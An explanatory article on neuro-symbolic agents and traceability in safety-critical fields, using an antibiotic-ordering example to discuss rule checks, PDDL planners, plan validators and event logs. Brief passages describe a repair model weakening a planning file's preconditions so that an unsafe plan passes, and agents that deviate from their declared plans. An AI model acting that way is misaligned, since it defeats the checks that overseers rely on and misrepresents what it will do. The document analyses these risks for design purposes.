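# Neuro-symbolic agents and the traceability of safety-critical AI

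## Hybrid agents and the claim about traceability

A neuro-symbolic hybrid agent is a computer system that pursues a goal using a neural network, today usually a large language model, and a symbolic component that follows explicit rules. Both take part while the system runs. Researchers propose such agents for hospitals, drug manufacturing and other fields where an error can injure someone. They often argue that an outsider can trace a decision back to its causes more easily if it passed through explicit rules than if it came from a neural network alone.

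### The parts, and why people join them

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It writes in tokens, each a short word or part of one. At each step, the model takes in the text so far, up to a limit called its context window, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software around it picks one, and the model runs again on the lengthened text. None of these steps requires a stated rule. A model may reliably avoid recommending penicillin for allergic patients, but that behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers acting together, so a pharmacist cannot open the model and find a line that forbids the drug.

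An agent pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, such as a database or a hospital's ordering system. When a language model controls the agent, the model writes a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text from which the model produces its next step.

A symbolic component works on named facts, such as "this patient is allergic to penicillin", and stated rules, such as "if a patient is allergic to a class of drugs, order nothing from that class". Planners, rule engines, logic programs and knowledge graphs (networks of named things joined by labelled links) are all symbolic. MYCIN, which a Stanford group began in the early 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics, used an inference engine to chain if-then rules together, as *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes. It had no neural network, so a physician had to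 type in the facts of each case in answer to the program's questions.

A language model can do that typing. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) gives the example of a drug manufacturer that must read a supplier's letter and judge whether the promised correction deals with the cause of a contamination. No rule engine can do this, but a language model can attempt it. Its answer may be perfectly formatted but factually wrong, and the hope is that rules will catch some of those errors.

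*Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine* (Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, 2026) counts a clinical system as hybrid only if its symbolic component is active while the system produces its answer. The review excludes models that used medical knowledge only in training, and models that look up passages of plain text with no structured facts behind them.

### An antibiotic order, joined four ways

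Suppose a hospital doctor asks an agent to order an antibiotic for a patient whose chart lists a penicillin allergy and whose latest blood test shows poor kidney function. The agent has to read the notes, choose a drug, set a dose and place the order. It can go wrong by choosing a drug from the penicillin family, or a safe drug at a dose that the patient's kidneys clear too slowly.

Human prescribers make both kinds of mistake. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* cites a 1972 hospital study by Roberts and Visconti, in which experts reviewed 112 patients who needed an antibiotic and had received irrational treatment. The dose was inappropriate in 18.7% of these cases, and 2.7% of the patients were allergic to the drug they were given.

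How much the rules help depends on what they can do to the model's output. Gorenshtein and colleagues sort hybrid systems into four patterns by symbolic authority, meaning how far the symbolic component can override or reject the neural network's output. In their notation, *x* is the clinical input, 𝒩 the neural network and 𝒦 the body of symbolic knowledge.

The weakest pattern is structured output, *F*₁(*x*) = Parse(𝒩(*x*)). The model reads the notes and fills in a form with fields for drug, dose and route, and software passes the form to a database or a reasoning program. Nothing checks the form against the allergy list, so if the model enters amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, the software passes along a machine-readable order for the wrong drug.

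In rule-guided generation, developers put the rules into the prompt: *F*₂(*x*) = 𝒩(*x* ⊕ *R*), where *R* is the set of rules and ⊕ means joining two texts. The prompt now includes instructions never to order a penicillin for a patient with this allergy and to adjust the dose to kidney function. The model will usually comply, but compliance is not guaranteed, and the record proves only that a rule was in the prompt, not that it affected the choice.

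Knowledge retrieval adds facts, rather than instructions, to the model's input: *F*₃(*x*) = 𝒩(*x* ⊕ Retrieve(*x*, 𝒦)). Before the model answers, software queries a knowledge graph and adds the results to the input, for instance that amoxicillin *is a* penicillin and that the patient *is allergic to* penicillins. These facts provide a warning that the name "amoxicillin" does not, but the model still determines the final answer.

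Gorenshtein and colleagues rank retrieval above rules in the prompt because curated facts narrow what the model is likely to produce. This ranking is questionable because their own diagram places rules in the prompt further along the scale of authority than retrieval, and neither method can stop a bad order.

Iterative validation can. The symbolic component checks each draft and releases only a draft *z* for which a constraint function gives 𝒞(*z*) = 1. The procedure is a loop:

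1. The model drafts an order.
2. The symbolic component checks the draft against its rules and returns either "valid" or a list of errors.
3. If the draft is valid, the agent places the order. Otherwise the model drafts again, with the errors added to its input.
4. After a fixed number of failed attempts the agent abstains, and a person has to take over.

For the patient above, the model might prescribe amoxicillin in its first draft, which the allergy rule rejects. In the second, it prescribes a drug from another family at the usual dose, which the kidney rule rejects. The third draft passes. A log would show both rejections, with the rule and the chart entry that caused each. None of the weaker patterns produces such a record by itself.

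A symbolic guardrail is a coded check that blocks an agent's action if it breaks an explicit rule. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) contrasts these checks with neural guardrails, which use one model to monitor another. Neural guardrails make a violation less likely, while a symbolic guardrail can guarantee that a particular violation never goes through, though only for the kind of requirement it encodes.

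That limit affects the design that Rombach and colleagues describe, in which a model classifies a manufacturing fault as minor, major or critical, and a symbolic layer confirms that the answer is one of the three and that "critical" triggers a notice to the regulator. If the model labels a critical fault "minor", the answer passes both checks. Rombach and colleagues concede that the checks a machine can verify catch little, and that the conditions people care about most, such as whether a remedy addresses the root cause, cannot be formally verified. In the antibiotic case, a rule engine can establish that the drug is not a penicillin, but not that the patient has a bacterial infection.

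### The claim

The claim is that deterministic components make an agent's decisions more traceable than those of a purely neural agent, so safety-critical fields should prefer agents that have them. Abou Ali and Dornaika (2025) argue a version of this in the survey *Agentic AI*. They rate the transparency of symbolic systems as inherently high and that of neural systems as inherently low, and they report that symbolic systems dominate safety-critical fields such as healthcare. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), another survey, likewise advises developers to leave language to the neural model and hand correctness and side effects to deterministic components, because this improves auditability and governance.

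The claim depends heavily on its "therefore". Someone could agree that rules leave better records and still choose a neural agent that harms fewer patients, or ask whether careful logging of a neural agent would give nearly the same record for less money. The claim also covers very different kinds of system. It seems plausible for an agent whose rules can reject an order, but much less so for one that only fills in a form, and a vendor could call both neuro-symbolic.

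A trace records the inputs, rules and steps that produced a decision. Traceability is how well a reader can reconstruct the decision from the trace. It is easily confused with qualities that often accompany it.

Traceability differs most plainly from accuracy. An agent can leave a flawless trace of a wrong order if it applies an outdated dosing rule, and a neural agent can choose the right drug but leave almost no trace. Traceability also differs from safety, since a guardrail that blocks the amoxicillin without writing a log protects the patient but leaves no record for an investigator. Explainability concerns whether a person can understand the reasons given. A language model asked why it chose a drug will produce a fluent answer, but it writes that answer after the choice, and the answer may not describe what caused the choice. A trace, on the other hand, can be complete and correct but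 unreadable.

Auditability is a stricter requirement still, because an outside reviewer must be able in practice to use the trace to check the system against a standard. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditability, which is a property of the system, from auditing (the work of reconstructing what happened) and accountability (the ability to establish whether the system complied and who is responsible). The paper proves that if a rule depends on a field the log does not keep, nobody can determine from the log whether the system obeyed the rule, however many other events it holds. For example, a hospital that logs every drug order but not the kidney result behind it cannot show from the log that any dose was correct.

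### Deterministic does not mean symbolic

A component is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever the input and stored state are the same. It is symbolic if it works on named facts and rules. A component can have either property without the other, though advocates often use the two words interchangeably.

Language models are usually non-deterministic because the software normally picks each token partly by chance. Developers can remove this chance by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token, but a hosted model can still give different answers to identical prompts. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this to batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round as they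 add, the order can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is picked, and all the later text then depends on that token. The same request for an antibiotic could therefore yield one drug when the server is quiet and another when it is busy.

Engineers can remove the variation by performing the additions in the same sequence for every batch. The resulting neural network is deterministic but contains no explicit rules, and it runs more slowly. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured one step of text generation at 19.4 milliseconds on ordinary software and 88.4 with the fixed sequence. Its method, which keeps the shape of the batch constant instead, took 32.6. The method's guarantee holds only for the same model weights, hardware and software, so a hospital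 whose supplier has replaced its chips might be unable to reproduce last year's order. As of January 2026, according to *LLM-42* (2026), operators largely confined deterministic generation to debugging and verification.

The reverse case, a symbolic system whose output varies between runs, is just as easy to build. A planner that uses only named actions and explicit rules may still return different plans for the same problem if it breaks ties at random or returns the best plan it has found when time runs out.

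A hybrid agent usually combines deterministic and non-deterministic components. Its rule engine always gives the same verdict on the same draft, but the model may write a different draft each time. An investigator who has the stored draft can replay the check exactly. Replaying the whole decision is harder, and the claim about "deterministic components" tends to leave out this difference.

### Five questions for a trace

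How traceable a decision is depends on which of five questions someone can answer from its record. For the antibiotic order they look like this:

1. What happened? The record should show which data the agent read, which drafts it produced, which of them failed, and what it finally ordered.
2. Can it be replayed? Given the same chart and the same stored state, the agent should produce the same order again.
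3. Which input and which rule produced the decision? Here the allergy entry and the penicillin rule excluded amoxicillin, and the kidney result and the dosing rule changed the dose.
4. Were the inputs true? The allergy entry may belong to another patient, and the kidney result may be three weeks old.
5. Why is the rule right? Someone should be able to find the medical reason for the rule, and judge whether it holds for this patient.

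Nian and colleagues also list five questions for an auditor: what happened, in what context, whether the system complied, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. A trace is usable only if the evidence is trustworthy, which it isn't if an administrator can edit the log undetected. But all five questions concern the system's conduct and the state of its records. An order can comply with every policy, in a log that nobody has altered, and still rest on a kidney result from the wrong patient. A trace can help by keeping the source and date of each entry, but it cannot establish that the entry is true.

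Rule-based systems do not automatically supply the reason for a rule either. A physician using MYCIN could type WHY to see the rule for which the program needed the next fact. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, tried to teach medical students from those rules and found the explanations incomplete. One rule barred the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight, but the rule base did not include the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. The program could therefore show that it had applied the rule, but it could not help a student judge whether the rule should apply to an unusual case. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not.

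## What a symbolic planner adds to a language-model agent

An agent can place an antibiotic order without having a plan. The language model picks a next step, receives the result and picks another. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) calls this implicit planning. In explicit planning, the agent produces the whole sequence of steps before carrying out any of them. A symbolic planner is a program that finds such a sequence by search, using a written description of what each action requires and what it changes.

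### The antibiotic order as a planning problem

Classical planning describes the world as a set of facts, each either true or false. *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines a planning problem by its possible states, an initial state, a set of goal states, a set of actions, and a function that gives the state following each action. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan ⟨*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ⟩ is valid if the preconditions of *a*₁ hold in the initial state, the preconditions of each later action hold in the state produced by the action before it, and the goal holds after *a*ₙ.

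Most planners read problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which uses two files. The domain file defines the actions and stays the same for every patient. The problem file lists the objects, initial facts and goal of one case. A small version of the antibiotic order looks like this:

```
(define (domain antibiotic-order)
  (:types drug family)
  (:predicates (belongs ?d - drug ?f - family)
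               (no-allergy ?f - family)
               (kidney-result-on-file)
               (allergy-checked ?d - drug)
               (dose-adjusted ?d - drug)
               (antibiotic-ordered))
  (:action check-allergy
    :parameters (?d - drug ?f - family)
    :precondition (and (belongs ?d ?f) (no-allergy ?f))
    :effect (allergy-checked ?d))
  (:action adjust-dose
    :parameters (?d - drug)
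    :precondition (kidney-result-on-file)
    :effect (dose-adjusted ?d))
  (:action order-drug
    :parameters (?d - drug)
    :precondition (and (allergy-checked ?d) (dose-adjusted ?d))
    :effect (antibiotic-ordered)))

(define (problem this-patient)
  (:domain antibiotic-order)
  (:objects amoxicillin levofloxacin - drug
            penicillins quinolones - family)
  (:init (belongs amoxicillin penicillins)
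         (belongs levofloxacin quinolones)
         (no-allergy quinolones)
         (kidney-result-on-file))
  (:goal (antibiotic-ordered)))
```

A question mark indicates a placeholder that the planner fills with an object. Levofloxacin belongs to the quinolone family, and its dose depends on kidney function. The file does not list `(no-allergy penicillins)`, and the planner treats any unlisted fact as false.

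The simplest method is breadth-first search, which tries every one-step sequence, then every two-step sequence, and so on:

1. In the initial state, the agent could check levofloxacin for allergy or adjust the dose of either drug. It cannot pass amoxicillin through the allergy check, and it cannot order anything yet.
2. The planner applies each available action and works out what becomes possible next. After two steps, one of the states it reaches has both the allergy check and the adjusted dose for levofloxacin.
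3. From that state the agent can order levofloxacin, which makes the goal true. The planner stops and returns the three steps.

Larger problems have too many states for this, so practical planners guide the search with an estimate of the distance to the goal. One classical estimate, *h*add, ignores every way an action can make a fact false. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) found that *h*add's ranking of problems in three test domains closely matched their ranking by shortest plan length, with a mean rank correlation of 0.931. A neural model they built for the same task reached 0.400.

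The plan and the two files together give this record:

| Step | Facts it required | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check allergy, levofloxacin | Levofloxacin is a quinolone; no quinolone allergy | Problem file |
| 2. Adjust dose, levofloxacin | Kidney result on file | Problem file |
| 3. Order levofloxacin | Allergy checked; dose adjusted | Steps 1 and 2 |

An auditor can use the planner's record to see what the agent planned, rerun the planner, and identify the input and rule behind each step. The plan does not mention amoxicillin, but the auditor can check whether it was an alternative by deleting levofloxacin from the problem file and rerunning the planner, which will report that no plan exists. The record shows only that the file lists the patient as tolerating quinolones, not that the patient does. It also does not include the medical reason for the dosing rule.

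### Translating for a planner: LLM+P

Few doctors will write PDDL. LLM+P, the system that Liu and colleagues built, uses a language model as the translator:

1. A human expert writes the domain file, and supplies one example of a task in English with its matching problem file.
2. A user describes a new task in English, and the model writes a problem file for it, with the example in its prompt.
3. A classical planner reads both files and searches for a plan.
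4. The model translates the plan back into English, or software passes the steps to a robot.

Liu and colleagues tested LLM+P with GPT-4 on seven domains from planning competitions, with 20 tasks in each. In Blocksworld, where a robot arm restacks blocks, GPT-4 found a correct plan for 30% of the tasks when it planned directly with an example in its prompt, while LLM+P solved 90%. In Storage, where hoists move crates, GPT-4 solved 25% when planning directly and LLM+P solved 85%. Neither method solved any task in Floortile, where robots paint a pattern on a floor.

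Most of LLM+P's failures came from faulty problem files. In Floortile, for example, the model left out which tiles were connected, so the problem was unsolvable. A missing fact like this at least stops the process, but an invented one might not. If the model wrote `(no-allergy penicillins)` into the file above, the planner could return a valid plan to order amoxicillin.

Newer systems give the language model more of the work. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes one in which a language model directs a team of repair agents, including a syntax fixer and a "predicate stripper", until the PDDL files work. This saves expert labour, but it also lets a model make a planning problem solvable by weakening its requirements. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), the coordinating model's prompt includes a warning about files with lax goals or with constraints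 that are deferred instead of enforced. If no safe antibiotic order existed, the easiest repair would be to delete `dose-adjusted` from the preconditions of `order-drug`. The planner could then return a plan that is valid for the edited file but orders a drug without the required dose adjustment. A hospital that relies on the planner's guarantee should therefore not let the agent edit the domain file.

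### Checking what the model proposes: LLM-Modulo and VeriPlan

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam et al., 2024) leaves the planning to the language model and uses symbolic programs as critics. The loop resembles the iterative validation of a single drug order, but it checks a whole plan and uses several critics. Hard critics test whether the plan is correct, while soft critics assess matters such as style and may be language models. A controller combines the critics' feedback into the model's next prompt, and the loop ends when the plan passes every hard critic.

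For PDDL problems, the hard critic can be VAL, a program that replays a plan against the domain and problem files and reports the first action whose preconditions fail.

A planning system is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. LLM-Modulo is sound as long as its hard critics are, because it returns only plans that pass all of them. It is not complete, because it can only find plans that the model proposes. With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds, Kambhampati and colleagues report success on 82% of Blocksworld tasks and 70% of tasks in Logistics, a package-delivery domain. On Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same problems under misleading names, the figure was about 10%, because the model seldom proposed a plausible plan.

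*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar loop for everyday users. GPT-4 extracts rules from a user's request and translates them into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time. For example, "¬order U allergy-checked" means that no order is placed until allergies have been checked. The user confirms each rule in plain English and sets its strictness with a slider. A model checker, a program that examines every state of a plan for violations, then tests GPT-4's plan and returns any broken rules. GPT-4 gets three attempts before the user has to change something.

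In one example, a hospital counsellor must escort three family members, P2, P3 and P4, from a waiting room to a counselling room. Hospital rules allow the counsellor to take only one person at a time, and the counsellor cannot leave P3 alone with either of the others. The first attempts fail, so the user sets the strictness of one rule to 50%, reasoning that the counsellor might take P2 and P4 together.

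But this is the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle, which has a solution that keeps every rule. The counsellor takes P3 across, returns, takes P2 across, brings P3 back, takes P4 across, returns, and finally takes P3 across. A complete planner would have found those seven trips. With the propose-and-check loop, the user could not tell whether the rules were impossible to satisfy or the model had just failed to find the answer, and relaxed a safety rule unnecessarily.

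The sliders also make the check non-deterministic. VeriPlan samples rules according to their strictness and tests the plan against the sample, so a plan that breaks a soft rule may pass in one run and draw an objection in the next. An auditor would need to know which rules the program had sampled. In a study with 12 participants, Lee and colleagues found that people rated the system's output and usability more highly with the verification features, but the questionnaires measured their opinions of the plans rather than how many were valid.

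### How well language models now plan unaided

The original argument for these designs was that language models could not plan. *PlanBench* (2022), an influential set of tests, reported that even GPT-4 failed most of its Blocksworld test cases. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested a range of models on 600 tasks with three to five blocks each. The best conventional language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%, and no conventional model reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld.

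OpenAI's o1-preview, which generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers, did far better, solving 97.8% of the ordinary tasks and 52.8% of the Mystery version. But it solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems with up to 20 blocks. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 tasks under either set of names, in about a quarter of a second each. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (July 2025) compared nine models with Fast Downward and found that even the best did not plan robustly.

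This is no longer true of the strongest models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares language models with classical planners on 360 newly generated tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some tasks were very large, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each language model received the PDDL files and had one attempt per task, without tools. VAL checked the results. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. They included LAMA, a common baseline, and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. The researchers then repeated the test with all meaningful names replaced by random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

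| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The totals combine domains with very different results. In Childsnack, which involves making sandwiches for children with allergies, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks, while the best planner solved 31. In Rovers, which involves coordinating planetary vehicles, Gemini solved 16 tasks and LAMA solved 34.

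Recall of familiar puzzles explains little of the result. The model's reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains despite the random names. It never recognised the other four, yet it solved only seven fewer tasks in those domains than it did with normal names.

Other recent tests, mostly of weaker models, were less favourable. Debnath and colleagues renamed the predicates in Blocksworld step by step, without changing the problems, and their model's rate of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40%. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026), every model that planned directly fell to 20% or below at 30 blocks, while translating the problems for a planner, as LLM+P does, worked much better. In *PDDLCoder* (2026), however, direct planning with the newer DeepSeek v4 Flash beat every translation system tested except PDDLCoder itself.

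The benefit of a separate planning stage may also be shrinking. *Embo-Harness* (2026) tested robots controlled by OpenAI's GPT-6 series and found that adding a model call to split the task into subtasks first took more time and brought no improvement. Because the extra call was to a language model, the result is weak evidence about symbolic planners, but it suggests that writing down a plan is not useful in itself to a strong model.

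### What is left of the case for a planner

The most obvious remaining argument for a symbolic planner is that its plans are valid. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks and the classical planner Scorpion Maidu on 126. But a classical planner returns nothing when it runs out of time or memory, while a language model can return an invalid plan that looks just like a valid one.

However, Corrêa and colleagues caught the invalid plans with VAL, and a hospital could do the same. If a model writes a plan and VAL accepts it, the plan is as valid as one from a planner, because the guarantee comes from the domain file and the checker, not from the planner's search. The new results therefore weaken the case for symbolic search much more than the case for explicit rules. They also make LLM-Modulo more attractive, since its main weakness was the quality of the model's proposals.

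A planner can, however, prove that no valid plan exists, which VAL cannot do. Suppose the patient's chart also lists a quinolone allergy, so that the problem file no longer contains `(no-allergy quinolones)`. The only available actions are then the two dose adjustments, which lead to four states, including the initial one. None of these states contains an order. By examining all four, the planner proves that no plan exists, and the agent can hand the case to a doctor with that proof.

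Language models have been poor at recognizing when a task has no solution. O1-preview identified only 27% of 100 unsolvable Blocksworld tasks as unsolvable, and for 54% it wrote a full plan that could not work. *Scaling LLM Planning* (2025) reported the same difficulty in all the models it tested. In the renaming experiment by Debnath and colleagues, the model never declined to give a plan, even when it performed badly.

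*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026), a larger study, used a hidden PDDL model to judge agents that saw only English descriptions. It included 50 tasks in five domains, one of which was placing hospital patients in suitable wards and beds. Ten tasks were unsolvable, and the agents recognised this in 8.9% of attempts. The study deliberately used older models without built-in reasoning, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so current systems would probably do better.

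The gap may outlast other weaknesses. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of open models with up to 27 billion parameters to 1,040 planning questions. Larger models with longer reasoning were better at judging whether an action was possible and what it would change, but improved little at judging whether a goal was reachable. No comparable result exists for the frontier models tested by Corrêa and colleagues, who counted only valid plans, so it is uncertain how well those models recognise an impossible task.

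A planner that reaches its time limit without finding a plan has not proved that none exists. For problems that mix discrete steps with continuous change, such as a drug's concentration in the blood, no general method can always decide whether a plan exists. Even when a planner proves that a problem is unsolvable, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that the certificate doesn't help a person understand why. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) addresses this by having the planner identify sets of conflicting goals and a language model explain them to the user. A doctor would probably find "no listed drug satisfies both allergy rules" more useful than a formal certificate.

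A third advantage is that people or software can inspect a plan before the agent acts. The study with the hidden PDDL model suggests that this can matter greatly. The best configuration solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks when the models had to write a complete plan in advance, while the best configuration solved 40% when they acted one step at a time through tools. Agents in the second setting could have made a full plan first and followed it, so Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues attribute the drop to the agents rather than the environment. The agents looked up the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, and 84% of their failures came from an action whose preconditions did not hold. Adding a second copy of the model as a critic did not help. The researchers recommend a sound validator that intercepts such actions, which does not require a planner.

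Inspecting a plan in advance is of little use if the agent then does something else. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that deviate from their own structured plans during execution. Approving a plan constrains the agent only if ordinary software carries out the plan's steps, or at least blocks steps that are not in it. If a new kidney test result arrives halfway through, the agent needs an up-to-date record of the facts and a new plan.

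Finally, planners need little computing power and are easy to rerun. Those in the 2025 comparison used a single processor core and typically solved a task in seconds, while the language models needed clusters of specialised chips. *PDDLCoder* notes that direct planning, even where it succeeds more often, leaves no formal model from which a planner could regenerate the plan deterministically.

### The cost of the domain file

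All of these benefits depend on someone writing down the rules. LLM+P assumes that an expert has already done so, and *TESS* (2026) calls this reliance on expert specifications the main drawback of classical planners. Kambhampati and colleagues describe the expert's work as "once per domain", with a language model helping to draft the actions. Once may be enough for a puzzle whose rules never change, but a hospital adds drugs, revises its dosing guidelines and replaces its software. Each change could require an edit to the rules, which somebody qualified has to check.

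PDDL also forces simplifications. In the example, `dose-adjusted` is either true or false. The planner never calculates a dose, so other software has to, and an error in that calculation would not change the plan. Extensions of PDDL handle numbers, time and uncertainty, but many planners support only part of the language. Fast Downward, for instance, cannot use numeric quantities in preconditions. Kambhampati and colleagues count these limits as a reason to prefer critics, which can be any program that tests a plan, including a simulator.

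A plan is valid only relative to the domain file. Suppose the patient also takes amiodarone, a heart drug that, like levofloxacin, can disturb the heart's rhythm. The file has no rule about drug interactions, so the planner would return the same three steps and VAL would accept them, with a complete record of why each step was permissible. A pharmacist can spot the missing rule in a minute when the file has three actions, but it would be much harder to notice in a file that covers every drug a hospital stocks.

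## What explicit persistent state adds

To revise a plan halfway through, an agent has to keep track of which facts now hold, which checks it has finished and what it still has to do. It can leave this state implicit in the text of its context window or record it explicitly elsewhere.

### The context window and the store

If an agent has only a context window, the model has to infer the current state of the task from the accumulated text. For example, the text might give a patient's creatinine clearance (a measure of kidney function) as 60 millilitres per minute and later as 35. At each step, the model must infer that the second value replaces the first, and a reviewer cannot see whether it did.

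Persistent state is a record kept outside the context window, with named fields and usually with rules about how they may change. *SKILL.state* (Badhe, Tiwari and Chung, 2026) describes an extreme version of this design. At each step the model receives only its fixed instructions, the current record *S*ₜ and the latest observation. It returns its reasoning, an action and a proposed change Δ*S*ₜ. Ordinary software checks the change, merges it into the record (*S*ₜ₊₁ = *S*ₜ ⊕ Δ*S*ₜ) and discards the reasoning. The prompt stays about the same length, so the total text the model reads grows in proportion to the number of steps rather than to its square.

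A record like this can be very small. *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) treats two histories as equivalent if every possible continuation requires the same outputs after either of them. If the histories fall into *N* such groups, the agent needs log₂ *N* bits to finish the task correctly. An agent that only has to choose between two drugs, at two doses each, needs two bits.

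An auditor needs more information than the agent needs to choose a dose. A clearance of 35 leads to the same dose whether it dates from this morning or three weeks ago, so the agent can drop the date and still finish, but the auditor then cannot tell that the result was old. Badhe and colleagues accept that their method fails when the task is to audit or explain past actions. Discarding history can also impair the system itself, as in the 2018 Uber crash, where the car's software discarded a pedestrian's tracking history each time it reclassified her.

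### Four kinds of record

A finite-state machine is the strictest kind. It has a finite set of states *Q*, a set of actions *A*, a starting state *q*₀ and a transition function δ: *Q* × *A* → *Q*, which gives the next state for each state and action. The antibiotic order could have the states "reading chart", "drafting", "checking", "ready", "ordered" and "referred to doctor". If the action "place order" leads to "ordered" only from "ready", the agent cannot order an unchecked drug, whatever the model writes.

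This holds only if ordinary software runs the state machine. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) put the full list of transitions in the prompt and asked language models to keep track of the state. With 2 states and 40 actions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was only about 50% accurate by the end of a 50-step task. With 40 states and 2 actions it reached 100%, which suggests that the difficulty was finding the right rule among many similar ones. Newer models would probably do better, but a lookup table does not make this mistake.

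A belief-desire-intention record separates what the agent takes to be true, the goals it may pursue, and the plans it has committed to. For the antibiotic order, the allergy is a belief, treating the infection is a desire, and ordering levofloxacin at a reduced dose is an intention. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that the language model only propose beliefs and plans, while explicit rules determine when to adopt a plan, whether circumstances still support it, and when to reconsider it. The rules could then suspend the intention to order the old dose if a new kidney result came in.

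Abou Ali and Dornaika object to describing language-model agents in terms of beliefs and intentions. They call this "conceptual retrofitting", because an agent that merely chains prompts has no separate store of beliefs. The complaint is fair as a point about labels, but some hybrid agents do keep explicit beliefs and intentions. In ChatBDI, for example, a language model updates the beliefs and selects the intentions, according to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025). Even then, a reviewer can see which intention the model selected, but not a rule that explains the selection.

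A blackboard is a shared record through which several components coordinate. One component posts a patient's allergy, a second responds by ruling out a family of drugs, and a third proposes a dose. ActiveGraph, the system in *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026), works much like this. Its components react to changes in a shared graph and do not instruct one another. The coordination therefore leaves a record, but any blackboard needs a rule for when two components write to the same field at once.

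The last kind, an append-only event log, stores changes instead of the current state. Software adds entries at the end and never edits old ones. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025), which describes a toolkit for programming agents, reports that saving an event takes under a millisecond. In *L3M* (2026), the software stores each entry before starting the action that the entry authorises, so a crash cannot leave an action without a record.

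### Rebuilding the antibiotic order from its log

A short log for the antibiotic order might look like this. The last column gives the earlier events that led to each entry.

```
No.  Time      Event   Content                              Actor         Cause
 1   09:00:02  goal    order antibiotic, patient 4471       doctor        -
 2   09:00:03  fact    allergy: penicillins                 chart         1
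 3   09:00:04  fact    clearance: 35 mL/min, taken 07:10    laboratory    1
 4   09:00:11  draft   amoxicillin 500 mg every 8 h         model call 1  1
 5   09:00:11  reject  allergy rule                         rule engine   2, 4
 6   09:00:18  draft   levofloxacin 750 mg every 24 h       model call 2  5
 7   09:00:18  reject  kidney rule                          rule engine   3, 6
 8   09:00:26  draft   levofloxacin 750 mg every 48 h       model call 3  7
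 9   09:00:26  accept  all rules                            rule engine   2, 3, 8
10   09:00:27  order   levofloxacin 750 mg every 48 h       order system  9
```

A reviewer rebuilds the agent's state by starting from an empty record *S*₀ and applying the events in order, *S*ₙ = *f*(*S*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ), where *f* is a fixed function. A "fact" event fills a field, a "draft" becomes the current draft, and a "reject" moves that draft to the list of failures. Stopping after event 7 gives the agent's state at 09:00:20.

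| Field | After event 3 | After event 7 | After event 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Drafting | Drafting | Ordered |
| Allergy | Penicillins | Penicillins | Penicillins |
| Clearance | 35 mL/min | 35 mL/min | 35 mL/min |
| Failed drafts | None | Amoxicillin; levofloxacin every 24 h | Amoxicillin; levofloxacin every 24 h |
| Current draft | None | None | Levofloxacin every 48 h |

ActiveGraph also makes the model calls replayable by storing every response under a fingerprint of the full request. During replay, the software looks up the stored response instead of calling the model. A strict mode compares the replayed events with the originals and stops at the first difference. *SenWorld* (2026), which describes a simulator built on a similar log, notes that fixing the simulator's random seed does not control an outside language model, so the model's responses must be recorded too.

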